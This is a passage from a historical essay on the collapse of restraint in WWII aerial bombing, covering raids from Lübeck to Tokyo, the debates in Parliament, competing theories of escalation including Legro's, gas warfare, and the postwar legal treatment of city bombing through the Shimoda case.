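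The dispute was almost entirely about whether the plan would work. Tizard told the air minister, Sir Archibald Sinclair, that he did not fundamentally disagree with the policy. By the autumn Portal was making the case for more bombers by telling the Chiefs of Staff that a larger force could make 25 million Germans homeless and kill almost a million, according to the Government of Canada. Its historians call his view of the German economy "wildly wrong", and German arms production rose by 80 per cent in 1942.

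### From Lübeck to Dresden

Harris needed a success to keep his force together. The Ruhr was well defended and usually hidden by industrial haze, so he chose Lübeck, a medieval port on the Baltic. It was easy to find, had few guns, and was full of old timbered houses in narrow streets. On 28 March 1942 he sent 234 aircraft with roughly equal weights of incendiary and high-explosive bombs. The explosives blew off roofs and broke windows, which let incendiaries in and gave the fires air. The raid destroyed 1,425 buildings, severely damaged 1,976 more and killed 312 people. More than 90 per cent of the buildings were homes.

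Four raids on Rostock in April burned down most of its old town. Some crews had orders to attack the Heinkel aircraft works there separately, but it was back at full production within three days. Germany replied by bombing Exeter, Bath, Norwich, York and Canterbury in what the British called the Baedeker raids, after the guidebooks. By then neither government made much effort to match its reprisals to a particular breach by the enemy.

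| City | Date | Bombers | Deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lübeck | 28 March 1942 | 234 | 312 |
| Cologne | 30 May 1942 | 1,047 | about 470 |
| Hamburg | 24 July – 3 August 1943 | about 3,000 British sorties on four nights, plus smaller American raids by day | about 34,000–43,000 |
| Dresden | 13–15 February 1945 | about 800 British by night and 500 American by day | up to 25,000 |
| Tokyo | 9–10 March 1945 | 334 American | about 84,000–100,000 |

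Harris assembled the thousand bombers for Cologne by borrowing crews and aircraft from training units. The attack made some 45,000 people homeless and impressed the public and Churchill. Two more raids of nearly the same size, on Essen and Bremen in June, did much less damage.

Hamburg was far deadlier because the fires merged. On the night of 27 July 1943 more than 700 aircraft bombed a crowded working-class district in hot, dry weather. Hot air rising from the fires drew in winds strong enough to knock people over and carry the flames from street to street. Many of those who stayed in their cellars died of heat or carbon monoxide poisoning. Fire crews could not get through, partly because many were still fighting fires that a raid three nights earlier had started on the other side of the city.

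Two waves of British bombers attacked Dresden three hours apart, the second while rescuers and firemen were working in the open. The city was a railway centre behind the German front against the Soviet army, and refugees had crowded into it. British crews aimed at the old town, while the Americans who followed aimed at the railway yards. The Nazi government spread figures of 200,000 dead or more, and some writers repeated them for decades. A commission of historians appointed by the city reported in 2010 that at most 25,000 people had died.

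*Air Marshal Arthur Harris (1942/43)*, from German History in Documents and Images, puts the number of German civilians killed in air attacks during the war at 500,000 to 600,000. This is at the high end of estimates, and some historians put the number below 400,000.

The inaccuracy that Butt had measured explains the raids of 1942 better than those of 1945. From the winter of 1942–43 Bomber Command had much better radar aids and specialist crews who marked targets with coloured flares. These methods could still fail badly. In one raid on Berlin in 1943 the markers fell in the wrong district, and only five of the 468 photographs that analysts could plot were within three miles of the aiming point, according to the Government of Canada. But by the spring of 1944 British crews were hitting railway yards in France with some regularity, and by the autumn they were also flying over Germany in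 daylight. They still attacked cities, and flew more than 2,000 sorties against Cologne in three raids that autumn. Weather accounts for some of this. The Government of Canada describes a day when the same cloud covered Essen and a nearby oil refinery, and spoiled the attack on the refinery because it was a much smaller target. On clear days, though, crews aimed at cities because their commanders thought them worth destroying.

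### American bombing of Germany

The American air force entered the war with a different theory. Instructors at its Tactical School in Alabama had taught since the 1930s that the industries of a modern economy depended on one another, so destroying a few essential ones, such as electric power or ball bearings, would stop the rest without any need to attack houses. Crews would fly by day so that they could see the target and hit it with an advanced optical bombsight. In his 1943 plan, *The Combined Bomber Offensive from the U.K.*, General Ira Eaker gave special weight to destroying Germany's aircraft industry and told his superiors that no invasion could succeed without this air campaign.

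American practice differed from British practice. Crews usually aimed at a factory, oil plant or railway yard, and they accepted heavy losses to see it. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *America's Air War in Europe* (2024) cites a study of 2,051 airmen from 1944 that found only about 27 per cent survived 25 missions. When cloud covered Germany, as it often did, crews had to bomb by radar or radio. By October 1944, according to the magazine, 41.5 per cent of the bombs that American crews in England aimed by sight fell within 1,000 feet of the aiming point, against 5 per cent of those aimed by radio or radar.

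By the same formula, these figures give a CEP of about 1,100 feet by sight and 3,700 feet by radar. An engine works 200 metres square, like the one used earlier to test Article 24, would receive about one bomb in 14 on a clear day and one in 140 through cloud. American bombers also flew in large formations and all dropped their bombs when the leader did. This improved the average aim but spread the bombs over an area about as wide as the formation. If the works stood in a residential district, a precision attack through cloud would have been much the same as an area attack for people in the surrounding streets.

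The gap between doctrine and practice had causes besides imprecision. In *Under the Influence* (2019), Foshee, an American air force officer, finds that attacks meant to be precise "often shifted to area bombing", and that this varied between commands. The Fifteenth Air Force in Italy kept more steadily to oil plants, railways and factories than the Eighth in England. This was partly because the Romanian oilfields were within the Fifteenth's reach, but Foshee gives most weight to leadership.

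The choice between bombing military targets and bombing cities was clearest at the beginning of 1945. *The Army Air Forces in World War II*, the American official history, records that on 8 January General Eisenhower, the supreme commander in western Europe, agreed to release heavy bombers from the land battle to attack oil plants. On 3 February, nearly a thousand American bombers attacked the centre of Berlin. General James Doolittle, who commanded the Eighth Air Force, had protested that the raid would violate the American principle of attacking only military targets, and that people who had endured years of bombing were unlikely to give in after one more raid. His superiors told him to go ahead. After the bombing of Dresden, an Associated Press correspondent reported that the Allies had decided on deliberate terror bombing, and American officials denied that their policy had changed.

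### Tokyo

The Americans abandoned precision more openly against Japan. From November 1944 their new B-29 bombers flew from the Mariana Islands to attack aircraft factories from about 30,000 feet. Cloud often hid the target, and high-altitude winds that could exceed 150 miles an hour scattered the bombs. General Haywood Hansell, who had helped to develop the theory of precision bombing at the Tactical School, kept trying for two months with poor results. His superiors replaced him with Curtis LeMay in January 1945.

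LeMay sent his crews in at night, at 5,000 to 9,000 feet, with most of the guns removed from their bombers so they could carry more incendiaries. On the night of 9 March 1945, 334 bombers took off for Tokyo, and 279 of them dropped about 1,665 tons of bombs on one of the most densely populated districts in the world. The fires burned nearly 16 square miles and left about a million people homeless. The American bombing survey later put the dead at about 84,000, but many historians think 100,000 is closer. By August the Americans had burned large parts of more than 60 Japanese cities. That month they destroyed Hiroshima and Nagasaki with atomic bombs.

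American commanders argued that they could not destroy Japanese industry without destroying houses, because it depended on small workshops scattered among them. There were many such workshops, but this does not show that burning whole districts was the only way to stop the arms factories they supplied. Henry Stimson, the secretary of war, had understood that the air force would keep to precision bombing in Japan. On 6 June 1945, less than six years after Roosevelt had asked the governments of Europe to promise not to bomb civilians, Stimson told President Truman that he did not want the United States to get a reputation for outdoing Hitler in atrocities. In the same conversation he worried that the air force might leave no intact city on which to show the power of the atomic bomb.

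### Objections and replies

British ministers never told the public what Portal had told Bottomley. On 31 March 1943 the Labour MP Richard Stokes asked whether airmen had ever been instructed to engage in area bombing. Sinclair replied that the targets were "always military", but that bombing them at night "necessarily involves bombing the area in which they are situated" (Hansard (1943)). This implied that houses were hit because they were near the targets, when they had been the aiming point for more than a year. Sinclair knew this because he had presented the plan for incendiary attacks on industrial areas to the Defence Committee himself. When Stokes later suggested that the smallest target was now about 16 square miles, Sinclair said only that there had been "no change in policy", according to Hansard's *Bombing policy*. In December the junior air minister, Harold Balfour, told Stokes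 that he could not reliably estimate how many Germans had been killed or made homeless (Hansard (1943)).

Harris disliked the evasion too, for the opposite reason. In October 1943 he asked the Air Ministry to state publicly that the aim was "the destruction of German cities, the killing of German workers", and to stop presenting this as a by-product of attacks on factories. He thought his crews deserved a government that publicly defended what it ordered them to do. The ministry refused. In *The Gloves Will Have To Come Off*, an article in an RAF journal, Peter Gray argues that officials debated the legality of the campaign with more subtlety than critics admit. The careful orders of 1939 support his view for the early part of the war. But in 1943 ministers were still using the language of those orders to describe a policy that contradicted them.

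The best-known protest came from George Bell, the Bishop of Chichester, in the House of Lords on 9 February 1944. Bell had opposed the Nazis since 1933 and was not a pacifist. According to The Living Church, he prepared the speech with help from the military writer Basil Liddell Hart and accepted raids on arms factories, railway yards and oil refineries. He objected to treating everything around them as part of the target. He said that "to obliterate a whole town" because parts of it contained military and industrial establishments was to abandon any balance between means and ends.

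Bell relied on the unratified rules of 1923, quoting Articles 22 and 24, and on the Anglo-French declaration of 1939. He admitted that the declaration was conditional and that Germany had begun the large-scale bombing of towns, but argued that the distinction between military and other targets remained real. He then used reports of the raids to show that crews could not be observing this distinction. *The Times* had recently described successful attacks through unbroken cloud by crews who hardly saw the ground between take-off and landing. The same paper had called German bombing of Paris in 1940 indiscriminate because the aircraft flew so high. Bell's figure of 28,000 dead in Hamburg was conservative, as he said, but his figure of 74,000 for Berlin was much too high. He also asked the government to spare old towns that had their industry on the outskirts, naming Dresden first.

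Bell said that nobody knew whether bombing would shorten the war. He quoted a Swedish newspaper's view that the raids had put most Germans on a war footing, which Hitler had failed to do by decree. *The Manchester Guardian* had made a similar point in July 1942, when Britain addressed a message to the Germans in Harris's name, promising to bomb them city by city unless they overthrew the Nazis. Airminded's *You have no chance* (2011) relates that the newspaper, recalling the Blitz, thought such a threat would only have made the British work harder.

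Lord Cranborne, the leader of the House, replied for the government that the RAF had never carried out "pure terror raids", a phrase with the same loophole as Chamberlain's "mere terrorism" in 1939. He argued mainly that great centres of administration, production and communication "are themselves military targets in a total war" (Hansard, 1944). He listed the tank, gun and engine works in Berlin and added that every garage there had become a workshop. He said that nobody objected to shelling a town in the front line, and that these cities were in the front line.

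This was a more honest defence than Sinclair's, because Cranborne accepted that paralysing an industry might mean bringing the whole life of a city to a standstill. It also removed most of the protection that the jurists had tried to give civilians in 1923. If any large industrial city counted as the front line, their exception for towns near the fighting covered almost everywhere an air force would want to bomb.

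Cranborne cited evidence that the raids hurt the German war effort. He said that they had cut Krupp's output of heavy guns by three quarters in the first half of 1943, had cost Hamburg 400 million man-hours in three months, and were keeping up to 80 per cent of Germany's fighters away from the Soviet front. The production figures were wartime estimates. The point about fighters was stronger, although attacks on factories and oil plants would also have drawn fighters to Germany. Cranborne also argued on moral grounds that millions of people in occupied Europe were suffering every day and that only victory could help them. Bell agreed that victory was necessary, so their disagreement was about whether burning cities would bring it sooner, and neither man could prove his case.

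Lord Lang, a former Archbishop of Canterbury, thought the recent attacks went well beyond the government's declared policy, and was troubled by the pleasure people took in them. In the Commons two months earlier, Sir Alfred Knox, who supported the bombing, had asked whether it was wise for the BBC to gloat (Hansard (1943)). But Bell had few allies. Cartoonists ridiculed him, and he never received the higher office many had expected, according to *George Bell rose above national interests* (Warner (2023)). A small Bombing Restriction Committee printed his speech as a pamphlet and supported the writer Vera Brittain, who published a longer attack on area bombing that spring. George Orwell answered her in the magazine *Tribune*. He thought it dishonest to accept war while disowning its most barbarous features, and could not see why killing civilians was worse than killing young men in uniform.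 The laws of war distinguished between them because soldiers can fight back and most civilians cannot, but to many people in 1944 a worker in a tank factory did not seem very different from a soldier.

Churchill's criticism alarmed the Air Ministry most. On 28 March 1945, six weeks after Dresden, he wrote to the Chiefs of Staff that it was time to review the bombing of German cities "simply for the sake of increasing the terror, though under other pretexts". Portal objected to the wording, and Churchill withdrew the note. In the version that replaced it on 1 April, he did not mention terror and asked whether area bombing was still in Britain's own interest, since the Allies would soon need somewhere to live in Germany.

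## Competing explanations of the collapse

Writers have given four main explanations for the failure to restrict bombing. Bombers may have been too useful for any government to give up, or the law may have been too weak to bind anyone. Britain and Germany may have had an unspoken bargain that broke down. Or air forces may have already wanted to bomb cities and used accidents as a pretext.

The history of bombing alone cannot show which explanation is right. RAND acknowledged in the preface to Sallagar's study that examining a single failure biased the findings, because a recent war in which great powers had resisted escalation might have revealed other causes of restraint. Yet there was restraint even in the Second World War, when Britain and Germany both had large stocks of poison gas and neither used them against the other.

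Legro compared bombing with gas and with submarine attacks on merchant ships. Governments had condemned all three as inhumane between the wars, and in September 1939 Britain and Germany both wanted to avoid them. The stakes were the same in each case, so they cannot explain why the results differed so much.

| Method | Main rule in September 1939 | What Britain and Germany did |
|---|---|---|
| Submarine attacks on merchant ships | London Protocol of 1936, which both had accepted | Germany attacked largely without restriction by October 1939, Britain from spring 1940 |
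| Bombing of cities | no air warfare treaty in force between them, only conditional pledges | both held back until May 1940 |
| Poison gas | Geneva Protocol of 1925, which both had ratified | neither used it |

### Military usefulness

In *Aerial Bombardment*, Royse claimed that the more effective a weapon is, the less the rules of war generally restrict it. He reasoned that under ordinary law, a government can limit what landowners or traders do because it has authority over all of them, but no authority stands above governments when their military interests conflict. He concluded that a conference can ban only what the armed forces can do without.

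Royse found the same pattern in disputes that predate aircraft. In 1856 the European powers abolished privateering, the licensing of private ships to capture enemy merchant vessels. The United States wanted privateers to supplement its small navy, so it refused to sign unless the others agreed to spare private property at sea. Fisher's introduction to the book gives an older example. In 1804 the British government hired the American inventor Robert Fulton to develop underwater weapons, and in October 1805 he blew up a brig in front of the prime minister, William Pitt. Six days later Nelson destroyed the French and Spanish fleet at Trafalgar, and Britain soon lost interest in Fulton. Lord St Vincent, an admiral, had called Pitt a fool for encouraging a kind of warfare that the strongest naval power did not want.

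The theory that governments mainly restrict ineffective weapons explains the treaty record well, but wartime conduct less well. The powers gave up bombing from balloons while balloons were nearly useless, but they would not ratify the rules of 1923 or abolish bombers. In wartime, however, British restraint ended in 1940, when most crews could not find their targets at night. Germany abandoned the limits on submarine warfare when it had 26 ocean-going boats, only about a third of which could be on station at once. Their commander, Karl Dönitz, thought he needed 300. If the theory were right, restrictions on such ineffective weapons should have been easy to keep.

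The RAF had a high opinion of its own bombing, but faith in the bomber was at least as strong in 1938 and 1939, when British planners chose restraint. The theory therefore has trouble explaining why restraint ended, even if what matters is how effective a weapon seems to its owner. Gas is harder for the theory to explain. In a July 1939 review quoted by Legro, the British expected chemical troops to play a larger part in the next war than in the last. After trials that December, British officers concluded that they had "a potential weapon of great value". General Hermann Ochsner, who headed German chemical warfare, thought gas favoured the attacker, who could choose the time and place.

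Gas may have been less useful than it seemed because the enemy would have replied with gas. This is reasonable, but it attributes restraint to fear of retaliation rather than to the weapon itself. The theory also cannot be tested if a weapon counts as useful simply because governments used it. Royse's claim best explains what governments will sign, but it does not explain why they restrained their bombing in September 1939 or why they abandoned that restraint the following year.

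### Weak law

No government had ratified the Hague rules of 1923, which a 1934 U.S. Naval Institute article called "the best thought so far set in form", and the pledges of 1939 were conditional. If these weaknesses caused the collapse, clearer and more binding rules should have lasted longer.

Legro (1997), in *Which norms matter*, offers a way to test this. He measures the strength of an international norm, a shared standard of acceptable conduct, in three ways:

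- Specificity is how clearly the norm defines what it forbids, and how well people understand it.
- Durability is how long the norm has lasted and how well it has survived violations.
- Concordance is how widely governments accept it in negotiations and treaties.

The submarine rules were specific. A captain could not sink a merchant ship until he had provided for the safety of its passengers and crew. The powers had approved these rules at Washington in 1922, accepted them as law in 1930 and reaffirmed them in 1936, this time with Germany. The rules were weak on durability, because German submarines had sunk ships without warning in the First World War. The ban on gas was simpler still, but the United States and Japan had not ratified it and Italy had broken it in Ethiopia. The rules on bombing were weak on specificity, acceptance and durability. They had no agreed definition of a lawful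 target and no ratified treaty behind them, and air forces had recently ignored them in Spain and China.

Legro concludes that the strength of a norm was a poor guide to whether governments would observe it. Germany kept to the submarine rules for only about a month, while the weaker limits on bombing lasted about eight. The lack of enforcement does not explain the difference either, since the ban on gas held even though nobody could enforce it.

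The clarity of the submarine rules had some effect, mainly on what German officers had to conceal. According to Legro, a German naval staff officer suggested in a paper of 22 September 1939 that the navy give "silent approval" to attacks on darkened ships in areas where only British vessels operated. Captains would have to write in their war diaries that they had mistaken the ships for warships. Dönitz later testified that the navy never issued such an order. British airmen did not need to falsify anything, because their superiors adopted a broader definition of "military objective" in May 1940.

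### A bargain without a treaty

Fear of retaliation, on which the pledges of 1939 relied, can keep two sides within limits even if neither has promised anything. The American economist Thomas Schelling developed this idea of tacit bargaining around 1960, mainly with nuclear weapons in mind. The political scientist George Quester applied it to the air war in *Bargaining and Bombing During World War II in Europe* (2011), an article first printed in 1963. He pointed out that the restraints on bombing had lasted unexpectedly long, although most people remembered the war as almost unlimited.

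An example with invented numbers shows what such a bargain requires. Suppose Britain and Germany each decide every month whether to bomb the other's cities. A government gets 5 if it bombs alone, 3 if both hold back and 1 if both bomb. After either side bombs, both bomb every month for the rest of the war. The discount factor δ, between 0 and 1, is the weight a government gives to next month compared with this month.

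- Holding back throughout is worth 3 + 3δ + 3δ² + …, which equals 3/(1 − δ).
- Bombing at once brings 5 this month and 1 in every later month, which equals 5 + δ/(1 − δ).
- Holding back is at least as good if 3/(1 − δ) ≥ 5 + δ/(1 − δ). Multiplying both sides by 1 − δ gives 3 ≥ 5 − 4δ, so δ must be at least 0.5.

Each government must therefore care at least half as much about next month as about this one. This condition is harder to meet when one side expects to win or lose the war within weeks.

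Misread accidents threaten such a bargain just as they threatened the pledges. If the chance of one is 5 per cent each month, the bargain has a 0.95⁸, or about 66 per cent, chance of lasting eight months, but only about a 29 per cent chance of lasting two years, so an accident will probably end it in a long war. Yet the risk barely reduces the incentive to hold back, because if both governments allow for it, the minimum δ rises only from 0.5 to 0.5/0.95, or about 0.53.

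Much of the evidence fits the idea of a bargain. France blocked British raids because it feared retaliation, and Germany bombed Poland, which could not retaliate. Britain's raid on Berlin after the stray bombs on London also looks like punishment for a breach. But Germany had not responded in kind when Britain began bombing the Ruhr in May, although a government following the strategy in the example would have done so at once.

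The bargain also broke down for a reason unrelated to accidents. According to Legro, Churchill opposed unrestricted bombing on 7 May 1940 because Germany was stronger in the air. By 8 July, with France defeated, he saw no way to beat Hitler without "an absolutely devastating, exterminating attack by very heavy bombers". In the example, suppose mutual bombing becomes worth 4 to Britain instead of 1, while mutual restraint is still worth 3. No value of δ could then sustain the bargain, because Britain would prefer mutual bombing, the punishment for breaking it, to mutual restraint.

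Another objection is that the governments of 1939 did not think in these terms. Overy (1992), in *Air Power and the Origins of Deterrence Theory before 1939*, finds that nobody had a fully developed theory of deterrence before the war, although its origins go back to the years after 1918. This does not seriously weaken the explanation, since General Gamelin could fear German bombers without a theory. But the lack of a theory may help explain why the pledges were so vague about which act would bring which reply, which the example assumes both sides know in advance.

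### Legro's account of military culture

The bargaining model treats each government as a single decision-maker. Legro looks instead at the organisational culture of the armed services, meaning their shared beliefs about the right way to fight. Services promote officers who hold these beliefs, and they spend money and training time on the methods they favour. When war comes, they are best prepared to use those methods.

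These beliefs also affect how a service reacts when an accident crosses an agreed limit. A service that favours the forbidden method is likely to present the accident as deliberate and press for retaliation, while one that dislikes the method tends to accept that it was unintended and keep the matter quiet. To avoid circular reasoning, a researcher has to establish what the service believed from evidence other than the behaviour being explained, such as doctrine, planning papers, exercises and memoirs.

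Legro tests this theory against three older ones about unintended escalation:

- Friction was the Prussian theorist Carl von Clausewitz's word for the confusion of war. It makes accidents likely when operations are complex, fighting is intense and information is poor.
- The security dilemma arises because one side's defensive measures can frighten the other. It makes escalation likely when striking first brings a large advantage.
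- Standard organisation theory assumes that armed services are much alike and want freedom of action. They should therefore tend to escalate any form of warfare for which they have prepared.

In the table, "yes" means that a theory predicts an accident or escalation, and the last column gives the result.

| Case | Friction | Security dilemma | Organisation theory | Culture | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
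| British submarine and another British submarine | unclear | unclear | yes | yes | yes |
| British submarine and the German liner *Bremen* | no | no | yes | no | no |
| German submarine and the British liner *Athenia* | no | no | yes | yes | yes |
| British response to German bombing | yes | no | yes | yes | yes |
| German response to British bombing | yes | no | yes | no | no |
| Britain and gas | yes | yes | yes | no | no |
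| Germany and gas | yes | yes | yes | no | no |

Culture predicts all seven results, organisation theory three, and the other two theories two each.

The method is clearest in the submarine cases. Dönitz trained his crews to attack merchant shipping and never to miss an opportunity. On 3 September 1939 one of his captains, Lemp, sank the liner *Athenia*, although the navy had that day repeated its order to obey the rules. Lemp said the ship had been zigzagging without lights. Legro writes that neither claim was true, and that on such a clear evening the submarine was close enough to recognise a liner. Hitler and the head of the navy could not believe a German submarine was responsible, but Dönitz thought it quite possible.

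The Royal Navy relied on battleships and used submarines mainly for scouting and for attacking warships. A week after the *Athenia* sank, the British submarine *Triton* sank another British submarine, *Oxley*, by mistake. In December the submarine *Salmon* found the liner *Bremen* 2,000 yards away, surfaced and ordered it to stop, but a German aircraft drove the submarine off. According to Legro, the *Bremen* was then serving as a troopship, so the *Salmon* could lawfully have torpedoed it without warning.

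The two air forces differed in a similar way. Sir Hugh Trenchard, who led the RAF in the 1920s, put the moral effect of bombing at twenty times its material effect and kept officers who agreed with him. The Luftwaffe's instructions of 1935 ranked the defeat of enemy air power first, support for the army and navy second, and anything resembling a campaign against the enemy's home economy last. Germany required its heavy bombers to be able to dive, which made them less suitable for such a campaign. Legro argues that these differences explain why Britain seized on a stray raid in August 1940, while Germany had overlooked British raids in May. Churchill had doubted in September 1939 that aircraft would change the essentials of war, and Legro argues that the RAF's advice and the shortage of other plans changed his mind.

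The theory's perfect score is weaker evidence than it seems. The sinking of the *Oxley* did not break any limit on attacking merchant ships. Legro writes that friction would make escalation equally likely in all three submarine encounters, but his table lists friction as predicting no escalation in the encounters involving the liners. The sample is also small for judging any theory, with only seven cases from one war, and their results were known in advance.

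Historians also disagree about how committed the Luftwaffe was to strategic bombing. Legro notes that Williamson Murray found real interest in it among Luftwaffe officers, but replies that these officers never dominated the service as their counterparts did in Britain.

A more serious objection is that beliefs that stayed much the same cannot by themselves explain why bombing changed when it did. The RAF believed in bombing as firmly in September 1939 as in May 1940, yet for eight months it dropped mostly leaflets on Germany. The Luftwaffe preferred supporting armies, yet it bombed London for 57 nights. The defeat of France had left Britain with few other ways to attack Germany, whatever its airmen preferred. Legro can answer that Britain could have used more of its bombers against invasion shipping or in the war at sea. Culture may therefore explain which option Britain chose in the crisis,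 though not the timing of the crisis itself.

### Why neither side used gas

The Geneva Protocol of 1925 banned the use of gas in war but let governments make and store it, and Britain and France reserved the right to use it against an enemy that used it first. Few people trusted the protocol to hold. By the Munich crisis of 1938, Britain had distributed about 38 million gas masks. At the start of the war, Britain and Germany promised each other not to use gas first, but both kept preparing for gas warfare. Germany eventually made about 12,000 tons of tabun, a nerve agent that German chemists wrongly suspected the Allies also had.

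Legro finds that the armed services in both countries disliked gas. British Army officers remembered it as a complication that had brought civilian chemists into their affairs. The RAF did not want to carry fewer explosives and incendiaries to make room for gas. The German army relied on speed, and gas munitions and protective equipment would have clogged its supply lines. When incidents occurred, each side played them down:

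- In September 1939 Polish troops used mustard gas to defend a bridge at Jasło, killing several Germans. The Germans assumed, correctly, that the Polish high command had not ordered it.
- In the summer of 1941 German units reported five Soviet gas attacks. Twelve soldiers had mustard gas wounds, but their superiors conceded only that the Soviets might have dropped a single gas bomb.
- In December 1943 German aircraft hit an American ship carrying 2,000 mustard gas bombs in the harbour at Bari, Italy. Gas spread through the water and over the town. The Allies censored medical reports to hide the cause.
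- At Anzio, also in Italy, a German shell hit an Allied store of chemical weapons and gas drifted towards the German lines. The Allied commander told his German counterpart that it was an accident, and the German accepted this.

These reactions contrast sharply with Britain's response to the twelve aircraft that bombed London by mistake, but fear of retaliation could explain them more simply. Legro himself writes that General Franz Halder, the German army's chief of staff, stopped the foreign ministry from using the Jasło attack as propaganda, apparently because he feared it would start a gas war. In 1942 the British Army advised ignoring Japan's use of gas in China, because a British response might lead Japan to use gas in India. The Bari incident is weaker evidence about restraint, because the gas was American and the Allies had nothing to retaliate for.

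Legro answers part of this objection. By 1944 India was no longer in danger, but the British Chiefs of Staff still refused to accept the evidence from China. They may simply have disliked gas, as he suggests, but they may also have worried that a gas war in Asia would spread to Europe, where Germany could still attack British troops and cities.

The table of rival theories has no column for fear of retaliation. The closest column, the security dilemma, concerns the advantage of striking first. Legro mostly sets aside deliberate calculation because he is studying escalation that governments did not want. But even after an accident, a government decides how to respond, and the enemy's likely reply is an obvious part of that decision.

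### Fear of retaliation and military culture compared

Fear of retaliation explains the order in which the three restrictions failed. When German submarines sank merchant ships, British submarines had few German merchant ships to sink in retaliation, because the surface fleet soon cleared much of Germany's shipping from the seas. Britain could answer air raids with its own bombers, but only weakly. Either side could have answered a gas attack with gas almost immediately.

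The use of gas outside Europe supports the explanation that fear of retaliation restrained its use. Italy used gas in Ethiopia and Japan used it in China, against enemies that could not reply in kind. In June 1942 Roosevelt warned Japan that the United States would retaliate if it kept using gas. The Japanese army went on using it in China but hardly ever used it against American troops. The army's culture was the same in both campaigns, so culture does not explain the difference.

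In May 1940, Britain began attacking industry in the Ruhr, although senior British airmen believed that Germany could mount a far heavier bombing effort. Germany did not retaliate. These decisions are evidence against the fear of retaliation as an explanation, because that fear should have restrained the weaker air force more than the stronger one. They are also Legro's best evidence, because they match what each air force believed bombers were for. However, the German advance also gave Britain an urgent reason to act and kept the Luftwaffe busy in France.

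The end of the war in Europe is harder to interpret. In the bargaining example, a government with no future has no reason to keep the bargain. In early 1945 Hitler's government was close to collapse, yet German officers gave chemical stocks priority for scarce transport to avoid giving the Allies a pretext for using gas. After an accident at a depot in April, the high command proposed telling the Allies where the stocks were, but Hitler refused. Legro attributes this caution to the army's dislike of gas. But many officers expected to survive the regime, and they had reason to fear both Allied gas and a trial afterwards.

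Britain's plans show that dislike of gas had limits. In June 1940 General Sir John Dill, the head of the British Army, proposed using mustard gas on any German troops who landed in England, even if Germany had not used gas first, and Churchill agreed. Dill had less to lose from breaking the ban when the alternative was defeat. In July 1944 Churchill asked the Chiefs of Staff to consider gas attacks on Germany. Their answer is consistent with either explanation, since they preferred to keep using explosives and incendiaries, which they considered proven, and their planners also warned of German retaliation.

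Fear of retaliation probably did more than culture to prevent the use of gas, while culture helps explain why Britain, despite its weakness, turned so readily to bombing. The restriction on gas was also harder to loosen. Schelling observed that "no gas" is a simple limit, whereas a limit on the amount of gas would raise questions about how much, where and against whom. The pledges on bombing raised such questions from the start, so the British government could extend its targets from warships to city centres in small steps, which it could not have done with gas.

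## What became of the rules after 1945

No government ratified the Hague rules of 1923, and air forces broke the rules' main principles during the Second World War. After the war, governments passed over several opportunities to say whether bombing cities was a crime. In 1977 they adopted Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, which has tests very similar to those in the Hague rules and now binds most states.

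### The trials at Nuremberg and Tokyo

The Allies had some legal basis for charging Germans over the bombing of cities. The charter of the tribunal that tried the leading Nazis at Nuremberg in 1945–46 listed the "wanton destruction of cities, towns or villages" among war crimes, and Göring, the head of the Luftwaffe, was a defendant. But the indictment contained no charge about the air war, and neither did the indictments in the twelve trials that American courts later held at Nuremberg. The tribunal in Tokyo did not take up Japan's bombing of Chinese cities.

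In a passage quoted in Selden's *A Forgotten Holocaust*, Telford Taylor, the American general who ran the twelve later Nuremberg trials, wrote that prosecutors had no grounds for charging Germans or Japanese with bombing cities, because both sides had destroyed cities and the Allies had done it more effectively. Allied guilt would not have made German raids lawful, but Taylor also thought that all the major powers had bombed cities so freely that it had become an accepted part of war.

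The submarine charges suggest what would have happened if prosecutors had brought charges over the bombing of London. The British accused Admiral Dönitz of unlawful attacks on shipping. His lawyer obtained a statement from the American admiral Chester Nimitz that the United States had waged unrestricted submarine warfare against Japan from the first day of the war. The judges found that Dönitz had broken the rules, but said they had not based his sentence on those breaches. If the charge had been over London, the defence would have cited the Allied bombing of Hamburg and Dresden. The charge would also have been harder to prove, because the rules on bombing, unlike those on submarines, were not in a treaty.

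One court, the Nuernberg Military Tribunal, did discuss bombing when it judged leaders of the Einsatzgruppen in 1948. These SS units had shot about a million people, most of them Jews, in occupied Soviet territory. The defence argued that shooting civilians was morally no different from killing them with atomic bombs. The judges answered that attackers bomb a city to wreck railways and factories, and that civilian deaths are "an unavoidable corollary of battle action". They added that bombing stops when a nation surrenders, whereas the Einsatzgruppen went on killing Jews in places that had already surrendered.

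This was a sound answer to the defendants, but it described the air war poorly. The judges imagined a bomb that was aimed at a railway yard and hit the houses beside it, whereas Portal's orders in 1942 had made the houses the aiming point.

Von Bernstorff and Mensching (2023), in *The dark legacy of Nuremberg*, argue that the failure to prosecute the bombing legitimised it after the event and weakened the law that governments wrote in 1977. They call this "judicial desuetudo", meaning that a rule lapses because an international court does not enforce it after massive violations. How much harm this did depends on how strict the law was in 1939. They regard it as restrictive, but no treaty in force defined a lawful target for aircraft, and the pledges of 1939 were conditional. A prosecution might have ended in acquittal, which would have done more damage than not prosecuting.

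Governments did little to repair the law in the next few years. In 1949 the International Law Commission, a United Nations body, declined to study the laws of war. *The 1923 Hague Rules of Air Warfare* (Hanke, 1993) quotes the argument that since war was now outlawed, "the regulation of its conduct had ceased to be relevant". According to minutes quoted by von Bernstorff and Mensching, members also feared the public would take such a study as a lack of confidence in the United Nations. The four Geneva Conventions of the same year protected hospitals, prisoners and civilians in enemy hands, but did almost nothing to restrict the bombing of cities. An American delegate told the conference that drafted them that it had not met to rewrite the Hague Convention.

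### The Shimoda case

In 1955 five survivors of the atomic bombs sued the Japanese government. They argued that the bombing was illegal and had given them a claim against the United States. Japan had given up its citizens' war claims against the United States in the peace treaty of 1951, and the plaintiffs argued that it therefore owed them compensation. Ryuichi Shimoda of Hiroshima asked for 300,000 yen and the four others for 200,000 each. According to Mizukawa (2025), in *Documenting Hiroshima 80 years after A-bombing*, one of the five died before the court ruled.

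In August 1945 the government had protested through Switzerland that the bomb violated international law. In the case, it said that it had made that claim as a belligerent, and that an objective observer could not easily reach the same conclusion.

The Tokyo District Court (1963) ruled that the atomic bombings of Hiroshima and Nagasaki were illegal. It held that existing rules can cover a new weapon by interpretation or analogy, even though, as the government had pointed out, no treaty mentioned atomic bombs. The judges accepted that the 1923 rules were not a treaty in force, but held that two of their principles were customary law. These were the limitation of bombing to military objectives and the ban on indiscriminate bombing of undefended cities. Customary law forms when states generally follow a practice and accept it as a legal duty, and it binds them without a treaty.

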